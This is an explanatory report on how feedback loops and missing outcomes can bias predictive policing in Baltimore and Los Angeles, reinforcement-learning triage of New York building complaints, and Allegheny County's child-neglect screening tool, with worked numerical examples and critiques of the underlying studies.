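The comparison with the one-month map is much closer. In the eight main settings, PredPol's gaps changed fastest on most measures, but the one-month map's racial gap in officers changed fastest in five of the eight. When the researchers also tried reporting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, PredPol was fastest on two of the four measures and the one-month map on the other two. They acknowledge that their findings on the speed of racial drift are not robust. Speed here means the steepness of the trend in either direction, so a gap that closes quickly also counts as fast.

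How long each model relies on old records probably explains much of this pattern. After 30 days, every record on the one-month map depends on where the simulation sent patrols. On day 300, the one-year map still includes records from before the simulation, which it treats as complete. PredPol keeps its old records but gives them less weight. As with the urn that loses old balls, a model's own patrols affect its predictions sooner when old records lose influence sooner. The one-year map may therefore just develop the same problem more slowly, and 300 days is too short to tell.

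### Drift towards white neighbourhoods

Black neighbourhoods received more policing on average in most of the simulations. But when the models learned from all crimes, officers gradually shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. PredPol most often over-policed mostly white places such as Mount Vernon and Canton, meaning that their share of officers exceeded their share of crime. When PredPol learned only from aggravated assaults, officers usually shifted towards Black neighbourhoods.

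The likely reason is that the distribution of recorded crime across the city depends on whether all offences or only assaults are counted. When Semsar and colleagues counted all offences, white neighbourhoods accounted for a much larger share of the crime in the city's worst-affected areas than when they counted only assaults. The drift also doesn't have to favour whichever group starts with more police. All the models over-policed Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, even when they used records of all crimes.

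In every setting where the racial gap shrank, one group had more officers at the start and the drift favoured the other. If the average Black neighbourhood starts with 0.5 percent of the officers and the average white one with 0.4 percent, a steady drift towards white neighbourhoods will first close the gap and then open one in the opposite direction. A city that stopped measuring when the gap closed would wrongly conclude that its model had become fair.

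Some of the movement may not be feedback. The 300 days run from January to late October, and crime changes with the seasons. Semsar and colleagues mention this and chose not to run the simulation for longer because shifts in crime would become hard to separate from feedback. The two are already hard to separate within the 300 days, because none of the eight settings has a comparison run in which every crime enters the record regardless of patrols. The trends therefore combine the effect of the patrols with changes in Baltimore's crime that year.

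### One reporting probability for the whole city

Every crime in the Baltimore simulation has the same 0.4 chance of being reported, a figure Semsar and colleagues calculated from national reporting rates and the city's mix of offences. The simulation therefore can't reproduce the problem in Bogotá, where simulated forecasts went wrong because victims in some districts reported crimes less often than those in others. In Baltimore, reports reflect the true distribution of crime, apart from chance, and the distortion comes from detection, which depends on where officers are.

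Unequal reporting may still be hidden in the data. The study counts police records as the "true" crimes, so a neighbourhood whose residents rarely report crimes will seem to have little crime, and a model that sends few officers there will look proportional. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that the records are incomplete and suggest that future studies vary the reporting probability by neighbourhood.

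The detection formula probably errs in the other direction by overstating how likely patrols are to detect crime. It gives a single officer an even chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood that day, including burglaries and thefts, which police usually learn about from victims. Semsar and colleagues chose 0.5 as a neutral value because they had no reliable estimate. With reports included, one officer raises the chance that a crime enters the record from 40 to 70 percent. If the officer's detection chance were 5 percent, the increase would be only from 40 to 43 percent, and any feedback would be much weaker. The four settings without reports are even further from how police learn about theft, though they might suit an offence such as drug possession.

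The simulation also leaves out deterrence. The same crimes happen on the same days wherever the officers go.

### Is the model or the data to blame?

Researchers disagree about where such drift comes from. In the Bogotá study, Akpinar and colleagues attributed it to the data, because two different forecasting methods made similar errors when they were trained on the same uneven reports. Chapman and colleagues ran a PredPol-type model on crimes scattered at random and argued that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even if the historical data are unbiased.

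In the simulation, the police recorded about 30 percent of crimes by default and a larger share in squares with high forecasts. Some squares had a few extra crimes by chance, which raised their forecasts and then their recorded crime. By the tenth day, the squares had begun to separate into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one.

Chapman and colleagues also ran a small test in which patrols had no effect on the records. The same model correctly treated the random crime as background, and no loop formed. The squares also didn't separate when patrols gave a smaller boost and the default rate was higher. These results suggest that the model alone doesn't cause a loop, and that the records must also depend on its forecasts.

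Semsar and colleagues object that the test without a loop changed the data but not the model. They also object that Chapman's team sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions, so hot spots might have formed simply because there were too few officers. The second objection seems mistaken, because Chapman and colleagues describe a boost that rose gradually with the forecast, with no cut-off at ten.

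A more serious weakness is the amount of crime simulated. One version of the random test averaged ten crimes a day in each square. When Chapman and colleagues used lower numbers based on English police records, the model reinforced itself less, but its records also had little relation to the true crimes. They call these results inconclusive about feedback.

Part of the disagreement is about what "the data" means. Chapman and colleagues removed bias from the historical records, but how new crimes entered them still depended on patrols. Earthquake forecasting, from which PredPol borrowed its model, doesn't have this problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the explanation that "you have seismographs everywhere", whereas police have no instrument that records every crime.

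The choice of model still affects the results when crime records depend on patrols. Baltimore's three models started with access to the same crime file and used the same detection formula, but the neighbourhood gap grew in eight settings for one model and three for another. The models also placed officers differently on the first day, before any feedback. Semsar and colleagues conclude that both the model and the data matter, which fits the evidence better than an explanation based on either alone.

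### What the Los Angeles trial measured

The Los Angeles trial by Brantingham and colleagues is the nearest real-world equivalent of the Baltimore comparison, since it compared days when officers had an algorithm's map with days when they had an analyst's. It lasted 172 days in the Foothill division, 167 in North Hollywood and 239 in Southwest.

The racial make-up of arrests across the divisions was nearly the same on analyst days and algorithm days, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.70). In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 66 percent of arrests on analyst days and 67 percent on algorithm days. But only about 6 percent of arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes on the map, so the division-wide figures mostly describe arrests in places where the algorithm hadn't sent anyone.

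Arrests inside the boxes are more relevant, but there were few of them:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Black share, analysts' boxes | Black share, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 (adjusted for fewer days) | 26% | 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% |

These differences were not significant either (*p* = 0.40), and the Latino share was slightly lower in the algorithm's boxes in all three divisions. But there were so few arrests that the trial could have missed a substantial difference. A rough 95 percent interval for the change in Southwest runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

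Brantingham and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the arrests were biased overall. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine how patrols become concentrated after long use, so the trial's result is compatible with their own. An algorithm can do about as well as an analyst on the days they are compared and still concentrate patrols later.

Brantingham and colleagues accept that a feedback loop may be possible even when an algorithm learns only from reported crimes, but say the loop would lead patrols towards places where residents call for help.

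Patrols in the trial could affect crime, which the Baltimore simulation does not allow for. Mohler, Short and colleagues reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) that, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts', although the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Deterrence would lower the next forecast for the patrolled places, while detection would raise it. A simulation that includes only detection will tend to overstate how quickly patrols become concentrated.

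## New York building complaints: a triage system trained on past triage

The simulated patrol models in Baltimore learned from the crimes that their patrols detected. Software that sorts a city's building complaints could end up in a similar position, because inspectors confirm defects mainly where the software sends them. *Scaling the Queue* (May 2026), by Irene Aldridge and colleagues at Cornell Tech, tested such software on New York data and concluded that systems without equity objectives "actively degrade equity over successive training rounds". The paper gives good reasons to worry about this but reports no experiment in which it happens, and one of its results suggests the opposite.

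### What happens to a building complaint

New York's Department of Buildings enforces the construction codes in more than a million buildings. It receives about 100,000 complaints a year through 311, according to commissioner Ahmed Tigani's *Testimony Before the New York City Council Committee on Housing and Buildings* (2026). Conditions that may pose an immediate threat to the public get priority A, and the department responds to them within hours. Serious but less urgent violations get priority B. The department's figures show that the average response time for priority B complaints rose from 10.8 days in fiscal year 2023 to 17.6 days in 2025. That year, the department received 75,932 priority B complaints and responded to 58,160.

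The department must inspect all 311 complaints, according to an audit by the NYC Comptroller (2025), so in principle software that defers a complaint only delays the inspection. But when a complaint alleges that an owner has illegally converted a home into extra apartments, inspectors often cannot get in. In fiscal 2025 they gained access for 26.9 percent of these complaints and wrote violations in about a quarter of those cases, so about 7 in 100 complaints led to a violation.

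### Actions and rewards

Before an inspector sets out, staff have to decide how urgently to treat the complaint. Aldridge and colleagues want a program to recommend that decision. For a boiler, it can recommend inspecting or deferring the case. For a scaffold, it can recommend inspecting immediately, delaying the complaint, batching it with similar ones, escalating it or ignoring it.

They trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns which choices produce the highest total over time. They mainly used two methods. DQN estimates the long-run reward of each possible action, while REINFORCE directly adjusts the probability of choosing each one. The reward has four parts:

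reward = α₁ × speed − α₂ × cost + α₃ × equity + α₄ × retention

Retention refers to keeping homes in use as housing. The four weights add up to 1, so a city that gives more weight to equity must give less to something else. For the speed, cost and retention formulas, the paper refers back to an earlier draft, but it does define the equity term:

equity = −| *n*<sub>high</sub> / *N*<sub>high</sub> − *n*<sub>low</sub> / *N*<sub>low</sub> |

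Here *n* is the number of correct escalations and *N* is the estimated number of real incidents. "High" means the richest two-fifths of census tracts and "low" means the poorest two-fifths. The middle fifth is left out.

Suppose the richer tracts send in 1,000 complaints and the poorer ones 500, and the agent correctly escalates 300 and 150. If *N* is the number of complaints, both rates are 30 percent and there is no penalty. But if *N* is the number of incidents, and each group of tracts had 1,250, the rates are 24 and 12 percent and the penalty is 0.12. The agent's incentive to change its behaviour therefore depends on how *N* is estimated.

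An agent could also avoid the penalty by never escalating a complaint, so the other parts of the reward have to discourage that. The city can count an escalation as correct only after someone has confirmed the defect.

### How an area comes to look safe

Aldridge and colleagues point out that some areas have few recorded defects because few of their complaints were escalated, not because their buildings are safer. Whether retraining makes this worse depends on how analysts handle uninspected complaints.

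Suppose areas A and B each send in 1,000 complaints, and 200 from each area concern real defects. The city can make 900 visits, and its existing triage assigns 600 to A and 300 to B. If inspectors pick complaints at random within each area, they confirm on average 120 defects in A and 60 in B.

If analysts label the 1,100 uninspected complaints "no defect", the defect rate appears to be 12 percent in A and 6 percent in B. An agent that always takes the riskiest complaints first would then send all 900 inspections to A in the next round. An agent that divides inspections in proportion to risk would repeat the split of 600 and 300. If the analysts instead left out the uninspected complaints, the measured defect rate would be 20 percent in both areas, so there would be no reason to prioritize either one.

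The gap could even shrink. Real triage is meant to put the most serious complaints first, so inspectors might find defects on a larger share of their 300 visits in B than of their 600 in A. A model trained on that share would move inspectors towards B.

Aldridge and colleagues do not explain how they labelled uninspected complaints, so it is hard to tell which of these cases their agents resemble.

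### Boilers, heat and elevators

The largest test used 834,338 boiler records, about 8 percent of which listed a defect. The agents learned from 80 percent of the records and made decisions about the rest, roughly 167,000.

| | REINFORCE | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Records sent for inspection | 32% | 36% |
| Defects caught | 94.5% | 98.7% |
| Defects missed | 729 | 169 |
| Inspections that found a defect | 23.1% | 21.9% |

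The agents caught almost every defect partly because they asked for so many inspections. Aldridge and colleagues defend the false alarms on the grounds that a missed defect costs 26 times as much as a wasted visit. But they mention no limit on the number of visits, and a department that takes weeks to answer priority B complaints could not easily inspect a third of all complaints. When the researchers tried 128 versions of the reward, the share of defects caught ranged from 71 to 94 percent.

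The test also had information that a working system would lack. The researchers know that DQN missed 169 defects because the old records include the condition of boilers it deferred. Once a city relied on the agent, about 107,000 deferred cases could have no recorded outcome. The next version would then learn from the inspected cases, which would have a defect rate of 22 percent, compared with 8 percent for all boilers.

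Still, if DQN performed this well in practice, it would miss only 1.3 percent of known defects in the first round. That is a small error for a feedback loop to build on, unless most of the missed defects are in the same few neighbourhoods. The published results do not include the locations of the missed defects.

The heat test is much further from real conditions. A simulated agency handles up to four complaints a day for a year, and the simulation draws the result of each from probabilities based on past records. REINFORCE closed about 101 violations, against 80 for an agent that chose at random and 84 for a more complex version of DQN. Its total reward was about four times theirs, so most of the extra reward must have come from something other than closing more violations.

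Aldridge and colleagues list heat among the Department of Buildings' responsibilities, but heat complaints go to the city's housing agency (HPD), as City Limits reported. HPD closed tens of thousands of them without an inspection last winter, so an agent that handles four complaints a day has a far smaller workload than the real one.

For elevator complaints, the department's current rule scored better than both reinforcement learning agents, DQN and REINFORCE. The data covered 103,598 complaints, of which about 60 percent had closed without any action and only about 20 percent had led to enforcement. Over a simulated four weeks, the current rule scored about −446,000, DQN −459,119 and REINFORCE −463,117, where a score closer to zero is better. A table in the same paper gives different scores for the current rule (−413,777) and DQN (−431,596), but the ranking is the same. Aldridge and colleagues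 nevertheless write that reinforcement learning beats current practice in all "residential domains", a group that apparently excludes elevators.

### Near-parity and the missing second round

Under the department's current rules, the poorest fifth of tracts received fewer correct escalations per complaint than the richest fifth, even after Aldridge and colleagues accounted for severity. Tracts with more Black and Hispanic residents also received fewer. When the researchers added the equity term to REINFORCE's reward, it came close to parity between income groups but could process about 4 to 7 percent fewer complaints.

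This would be a small sacrifice, but the result is difficult to check because the paper doesn't give the size of the gap before or after the change, a margin of error, or the kind of complaint for which the researchers measured the gap.

They also present the 4 to 7 percent as consistent with a theoretical bound from Liu and Garg, who studied how New York's Parks Department divides its inspectors. In Liu and Garg's model, the efficiency lost to fairness is not always small. It depends on how much the boroughs differ and how much spare capacity the city has, and Liu and Garg expected it to be considerable in New York. In their simulation, the most equitable plan was 12.8 percent less efficient than the most efficient one, while a compromise plan was only 1 percent less efficient and still removed 46 percent of the inequity. A loss of 4 to 7 percent is therefore plausible, but it does not follow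 from Liu and Garg's theorem.

The paper does not test successive training rounds. In each experiment, the researchers trained an agent and then evaluated it on other data, without letting the agent's decisions determine which outcomes a later version would learn from.

Their evidence from the first round doesn't support the claim either. DQN narrowed the gap between income groups even without an equity term, and Aldridge and colleagues write that such agents "narrow but do not eliminate" past disparities. The gap might widen again in later rounds, but someone would have to run them to find out. In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol began with smaller gaps than its rivals in most settings, and many of those gaps then grew. In their section on feedback, Aldridge and colleagues make a more defensible claim, that a loop "can" shrink coverage in neglected areas.

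More escalations may also not benefit every neighbourhood. The comptroller's audit looked at fines for owners of one- and two-family homes and found that the ten districts with the highest totals were disproportionately lower-income. It partly blamed the department's reliance on anonymous complaints. A tenant with a dangerous boiler probably wants an inspector, while a homeowner with an unapproved basement apartment probably does not. The equity term counts both escalations as a service to the neighbourhood, much as a crime forecast might count every extra patrol as protection.

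### A correction in the wrong direction

The equity term needs an estimate of how many incidents really occurred, including those that nobody reported. Aldridge and colleagues base theirs on duplicate reports, citing the method that Liu and colleagues developed for New York's street trees. If *C* is the total number of reports in a tract and *D* the number of duplicates among them, their formula for the reporting probability is

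ρ = 1 − *D* / *C*

and they estimate the number of incidents as *C* / ρ.

The formula is backwards. When more people report the same broken boiler, *D* / *C* rises and ρ falls, so a neighbourhood where everyone calls looks like one where people rarely call. In the original method, more duplicates in the same period mean a higher reporting rate.

The paper wrongly sets ρ equal to 1 divided by the average number of reports per incident. In the formula for the number of incidents, ρ should be the chance that anyone reports an incident at all. The paper's value would be correct if ρ were the chance that reporting stops after each call. If that chance were one-half, for example, a reported incident would attract two calls on average.

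Suppose a quiet area and a vocal area each have 1,000 incidents. Residents make an average of 0.5 reports per incident in the quiet area and 2 in the vocal one, counting incidents that nobody reports. If reports follow a Poisson process, the chance that an incident gets at least one report is 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup> in the quiet area and 1 − e<sup>−2</sup> in the vocal one.

| | Quiet area | Vocal area |
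|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports received | 500 | 2,000 |
| Different incidents reported | 393 | 865 |
| Duplicate reports | 107 | 1,135 |
| True chance of any report | 39.3% | 86.5% |
| Reporting probability from the printed formula | 78.7% | 43.2% |
| Incidents estimated by the printed formula | 635 | 4,626 |

The two areas have equal need, but raw complaint counts make the vocal area look four times as needy as the other. The "corrected" counts make it look more than seven times as needy, so the city would be better off with no correction.

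The correct calculation divides the number of distinct incidents reported by the true probability that an incident is reported at least once. This gives 393 / 0.393 = 1,000 incidents in the quiet area and 865 / 0.865 = 1,000 in the vocal one.

As with the hazards in North and South, the city can work out those chances from repeat reports if every incident stays open equally long. Each reported incident attracted an average of 500 / 393 = 1.27 reports in the quiet area and 2,000 / 865 = 2.31 in the vocal one. If μ is the average number of reports per incident, including the unreported ones, then the average per *reported* incident is

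μ / (1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>)

This equals 1.27 only when μ is 0.5, and 2.31 only when μ is 2.

The error would matter in practice if a city used the printed formula in the agent's reward. Suppose the agent can make 200 correct escalations. Making 100 in each area would be fair, but the formula would put the rates at 15.7 percent in the quiet area and 2.2 percent in the vocal one, and penalise the agent for the difference. To avoid the penalty, the agent would have to make about 24 escalations in the quiet area and 176 in the vocal one.

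For tracts with fewer than ten duplicates, Aldridge and colleagues propose predicting ρ from income, education, English proficiency and the share of renters. But they would fit the model to the ρ values of other tracts, so the error in those values would carry over to the tracts with the least data.

It is unclear whether the paper's experiments used the formula. The paper describes it as a step to carry out before each training cycle, but later calls the same correction the "highest-priority extension" of the work. If the experiments used it, the agent's target balance was wrong. Otherwise, the near-parity is presumably per complaint, which ignores every hazard that nobody reported.

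### Audits, random checks and promised response times

Aldridge and colleagues propose three protections against a feedback loop. The agent would get a bonus for escalating complaints from tracts with few recent escalations. Staff would regularly escalate a random sample of low-priority complaints so that the city learns what it would otherwise have missed. Audits would trigger retraining if the gap between groups became too large.

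The random sample is the most useful of these for testing the central claim because it would provide outcomes for cases that the agent would have deferred. But it would still miss hazards that nobody complained about. The United States has long used random checks of this kind in tax audits.

The audit is a weak check because it relies on the same estimates of *N* as the reward. With the printed formula, it would reject the fair split of 100 and 100, where the apparent gap of more than 13 percentage points exceeds the recommended limit of 5, and approve the split of 24 and 176. Even with correct estimates, a fixed limit of 5 points can miss serious neglect, because the city would pass if it escalated 4 percent of incidents in one area and none in another.

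They also recommend that the city publish the weights in the reward and suspend the system if it catches fewer defects than current practice over 60 days.

As another backstop, Aldridge and colleagues suggest adding minimum service rates for low-income tracts to service-level agreements. These rates would apply whatever the agent had learned. In a service-level agreement, an agency promises to respond to a certain share of incidents within a certain time. New York has required such agreements for 311 requests since 2008.

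Liu and Garg worked out which promises an agency can keep. In a simplified version of their model, a borough can make *c* inspections a day for one type of incident and accepts *s* requests a day. The chance that an accepted request waits longer than *z* days is then at most

e<sup>−(*c* − *s*)*z*</sup>

If the borough can make 12 inspections a day and accepts 10 requests a day, it can promise to reach 90 percent of them within about 1.2 days. If it can make only 10.5 inspections a day, it has to promise about 4.6 days instead. Cutting capacity by one-eighth makes the promised wait four times as long because the wait depends on the surplus of capacity over demand, which falls from 2 inspections a day to 0.5.

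The formula covers only accepted requests, so an agency could promise shorter times by ignoring more requests. To discourage this, Liu and Garg count each uninspected request as a 100-day wait in their simulation. They then compare the average cost of the same kind of request across boroughs.

They chose a compromise plan using Parks Department data from 2019 and tested it on data from later years. On the 2022 data, it reduced the measure of inefficiency by about a third and the measure of inequity by half, compared with what the department had done. But their best plans still dropped 80 to 90 percent of some low-priority requests, such as pruning, in many boroughs. That may be a sensible use of inspectors, but a model trained on the results would have few outcomes to learn from for those requests. The plans also set targets for whole boroughs, so a neglected tract could go unnoticed within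 a borough that meets its target. The researchers had presented their results to Parks Department staff, but the department had not incorporated them.

A further problem with such promises is that the first action on a complaint often produces no finding. The Department of Buildings aims to take a first action within 40 days on several kinds of complaint. In fiscal 2025, it met this target for 99.8 percent of complaints about work without a permit, but only 39.6 percent of complaints about failure to maintain a building. For illegal conversions, it met the target 97.5 percent of the time, even though inspectors got inside in only 26.9 percent of cases. A promise meant to prevent a feedback loop would therefore have to cover completed inspections.

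### Software already in use

There is no sign that New York or any other city had used this kind of reinforcement-learning triage for building complaints by late 2026. Aldridge and colleagues describe their results as prototypes. In one test, triage models failed on held-out data from 2020, and the researchers take this as a reason not to deploy the models without further trials.

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools that city agencies used in 2025. The Department of Buildings, HPD and the Parks Department each reported none. Their reports don't prove that they used none, because the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to a state audit covered by City & State (2026).

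The Buildings entry gives reason for doubt because it doesn't list a scoring method the department says it uses. Tigani told the council in March 2026 that his department uses "data analytics" to give potentially at-risk buildings a risk score and then inspects them without waiting for a complaint, a practice that began in March 2025. The scoring method may be too simple to meet the inventory's definition of an algorithmic tool, or the department may have left it out.

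The programme follows from a 2024 law requiring a predictive model of structural collapse risk (New York City Council, *NYC Council Introduction 904*, 2024). The model's inputs include past violations and relevant 311 complaints (SiteCompli, *NYC Council Updates for Owners and Managers June 2024*, 2024). Both kinds of record have the gaps that worry Aldridge and colleagues, and a building that inspectors have never entered will have few violations on file. However, the programme can send inspectors to buildings that nobody has complained about, which complaint triage cannot do.

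Tigani reported about 9,200 proactive inspections and 7,000 summonses in the first year. These figures include repeat visits to buildings with serious earlier violations, so they do not show how often the risk score leads inspectors to a new hazard.

The Fire Department has the closest working example of a regularly retrained model. Since 2019, its ALARM system has helped schedule inspections among about 330,000 buildings by scoring them from 1 (highest risk) to 9. Staff retrain it each month on five years of incident data. Its inputs include 311 calls, building characteristics and nearby felony crimes.

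ALARM is less exposed to a feedback loop than the Cornell Tech agents because it learns to predict fires, and a serious fire usually enters the records whether or not an inspector has visited the building. Inspections could still affect later scores by preventing some fires. ALARM also uses 311 calls, so two equally dangerous buildings may get different scores if only one building's tenants call the city.

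## Allegheny County: child neglect calls whose outcome is known only after investigation

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for people who think a child may be at risk. It has used a predictive model on real reports since August 2016, whereas New York's building-complaint agents were prototypes. State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse. Most calls (11,751 of 15,768 in 2017) concern neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and staff may either investigate these ("screen in") or dismiss them ("screen out").

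The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives staff a risk score to help them choose which child neglect calls to investigate. The county learns what an investigation would lead to only by carrying one out, so for a dismissed call it has a record of the complaint but not of an outcome.

### From a phone call to a score

After taking the details, the screener runs the tool, which searches county databases for everyone named in the call. The databases hold earlier child-welfare reports as well as jail, juvenile probation and mental-health records. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest one.

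For the highest and lowest scores, the software shows a default decision instead of a number. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, and to dismiss the call if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override either default. The investigators who visit the family never see the score, so it can't directly influence what they find.

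The score predicts whether, if the county investigates, a court will order the child removed from home within two years. Critics object that such a model predicts what the child-welfare system will do rather than what will happen to the child. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) replies that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency, because a judge decides and all sides have lawyers. That is a fair point about the last step, but a case usually reaches the judge only after the agency has investigated, so removal can't be independent of the decision to screen in the call.

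### What each version learned from

The first version combined two models. One predicted removal if the county investigated, and the other predicted a new call within two years if it didn't. The second model had an outcome for every dismissed call, but that outcome was another complaint. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why they dropped it. High scores could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling, and calls were the most racially disproportionate step in the whole process. (About 13 percent of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of the calls involve a Black child.)

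Version 2, which replaced it in November 2018, predicts only removal. Its developers had 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each covering one child in one call. They used only the 45,801 that the county had investigated and left out the other 44 percent. Leaving those out avoids the mistake in the building-complaint example, where uninspected cases are labelled "no defect".

The outcomes used to train Version 2 end on July 31, 2016, the day before Version 1 went live. Version 2, which replaced Version 1, therefore did not learn from decisions that Version 1 had influenced.

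The training data for the next rebuild is less clear. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that the county re-estimated the model on July 23, 2019, with new data elements and new weights, but its timeline doesn't give the years of the training data. Because the outcome takes two years to observe, a model finished that month could have used at most about one year of calls screened with the tool. Later versions could have used more, but it is not established that any did.

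A feedback loop may also arise without retraining. The tool uses a family's earlier contact with child welfare as an input, so an investigation prompted by a high score can affect the family's score after the next call. The county erases unfounded reports after one year and 120 days, which limits this effect.

In late October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use, without naming a version. The page also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", which is broader than a court-ordered removal.

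### What screeners hear and the model doesn't

Leaving out dismissed calls is safe only if they resemble investigated calls with the same records. Let *X* be everything on file about a call, and let *Y* be 1 if an investigation would lead to a removal. Let *D* be 1 if the county investigates. A model trained on investigated calls learns

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1)

but the county needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) for every call that comes in. The two differ if screeners act on something that isn't in *X* and that also helps to predict *Y*. As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, screeners have what the caller tells them as well as the county's data.

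Suppose 200 calls have identical records. In 100 of them, the caller describes something alarming, and investigating all 100 would lead to 30 removals. Investigating the other 100 would lead to 10. Screeners investigate 80 of the alarming calls and 20 of the others, which leads to 24 + 2 = 26 removals from 100 investigations. The model therefore estimates a 26 percent risk for any call with these records. The correct figure is 20 percent for all 200 calls and 14 percent for the 100 that screeners dismissed.

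With 200,000 calls, the model's estimate would still be 26 percent. Goel and colleagues prove that no method can recover the correct risk from such records alone if people based their decisions on unrecorded facts that directly affect the outcome. The investigated cases would give the right answer if a program had made the decisions using only recorded features and some cases of every kind were investigated. The records would also be enough if the unrecorded facts affected the outcome only through recorded information.

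Version 2 was a little closer to that last situation because it added the type of allegation as an input, which screeners had asked for. Version 1 did not use what the caller alleged. But a category such as "neglect" still omits most of what a screener hears in a call.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures show how hard this problem is to measure. They calculated risk scores for calls made before the tool existed. Among children in the highest risk category, courts removed 12.4 percent within 180 days if the county had investigated and 7.1 percent if it had dismissed the call. Removal after a dismissed call is possible because someone may call again. The difference is consistent with screeners correctly picking out the more dangerous cases, but also with investigations leading to removals that would not otherwise have happened.

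### Families with little on file

The tool's data about a family may also be incomplete, even when the outcome of the call is known. Virginia Eubanks wrote that the tool "unfairly targets low-income families" because it relies on data about people who use public services. For example, the county's files may not include addiction treatment that a parent pays for privately.

In their study of under-reported inputs, Akpinar and colleagues took this criticism as a starting point. They suppose that the true outcome is a linear function of the true features,

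*y* = α + β<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>*d*</sub>*z*<sub>*d*</sub>

but that the analyst sees *x*<sub>*j*</sub> = *z*<sub>*j*</sub>ξ<sub>*j*</sub> instead of *z*<sub>*j*</sub>. Here ξ<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the feature reached the file and 0 if it did not, and the chance of a 1 differs between groups.

They prove that when one feature is under-reported and both groups have the same true distribution of features, the model's weight on that feature keeps its sign but shrinks towards zero. The more under-reporting there is in either group, the more the weight shrinks.

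Suppose 1,000 families use public services and 1,000 use private ones, and half of each group has a history of treatment. The risk is 30 percent with such a history and 10 percent without. The county has records of all 500 histories in the public group but only 100 in the private group. The 1,400 families with no recorded history then include 400 who have one, so their average risk is 15.7 percent. The model therefore estimates that a history of treatment adds 14.3 percentage points of risk instead of 20.

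Even with the smaller weight, the county would still over-select the public group. If it investigates the 600 families with the highest predicted risk, it will choose exactly those with a recorded history, who make up 50 percent of the public group and 10 percent of the private group. With complete files, it would choose about 30 percent of each. Akpinar and colleagues call the difference between these rates the excess selection rate, which is 20 points for the public group and −20 for the private group.

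The gap can also narrow, for instance if the group with missing records really has the higher risk, but in their tests on real data it usually widened.

They also tested two remedies designed for unmarked gaps. One changes the loss function, the measure of error that the model minimises in training, and the other fills in values chosen to improve predictions. Both reduced the added disparity somewhat.

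How far this applies to Allegheny County depends on the version of the tool. Version 1 used records of public benefits, although the county says receiving benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families. Version 2 dropped the benefit records and most of the mental-health records because their format had changed, and added birth records. These changes probably reduced the problem, though fairness wasn't the reason for them. The tool still records whether a family has used publicly funded mental-health services.

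Some families have so little on file that the tool gives them no score. In April 2017, this happened with about 10 percent of calls. Under Version 1, staff investigated 23 percent of calls without a score, compared with 31 percent of those with a low score. When they investigated, they opened a case for 29 percent of the unscored calls and 35 percent of the low-scoring ones. These rates are no evidence that staff were wrong to investigate unscored families less often, but they don't cover what staff would have found in the calls they dismissed.

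### Fairness among families the county investigated

Vaithianathan and colleagues found that Version 2's AUC for ranking children by risk was 74.4 percent for Black children and 77.4 percent for others. But the test data, like the training data, included only children from investigated calls.

The county could equalise true-positive rates for Black and white children among investigated calls and still, across all calls, miss a larger share of at-risk children in one group than in the other, as with the lenders in Kallus and Zhou's simulation.

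Goel and colleagues tested established fairness algorithms on training data with missing cases. They used Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended. The table gives the gaps between privileged and unprivileged groups, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Gap in | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | False-positive rate | −0.7 | 7.3 |
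| Adult | False-negative rate | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Adult | Share selected | −3.9 | −11.4 |
| COMPAS | False-positive rate | −0.2 | 6.1 |
| COMPAS | False-negative rate | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| COMPAS | Share selected | 2.3 | −26.5 |

In five of the six rows, the gap was at least ten times as large in the test data as in the training data, and in several it also changed direction. But another algorithm scored slightly better on the test data than on the training data (0.68 against 0.63, where 1 is perfectly fair). Neither dataset concerns child welfare, so these numbers can't be applied to Allegheny County, but they show that near-perfect fairness in the recorded cases is weak evidence of fairness beyond them.

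Kallus and Zhou proposed weighting the recorded cases so that they resemble everyone the policy will affect. This requires data on the features of that whole population. Allegheny County has something close to this for the calls it receives, because it keeps records of dismissed calls, at least for a time. Analysts could weight the 45,801 investigated records to resemble all 82,211. That would correct for differences in the recorded features, but not for differences in what the screener heard and didn't record.

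A better check uses an outcome that can be observed whether or not the county investigates. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked all 82,211 records to those of the children's hospital that most local families use. Children whose calls fell into the high-risk category had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury. This supports the tool, because doctors treat injured children whatever a call screener decided. But the odds ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for others, so a high score was a weaker sign of later injury for Black children.

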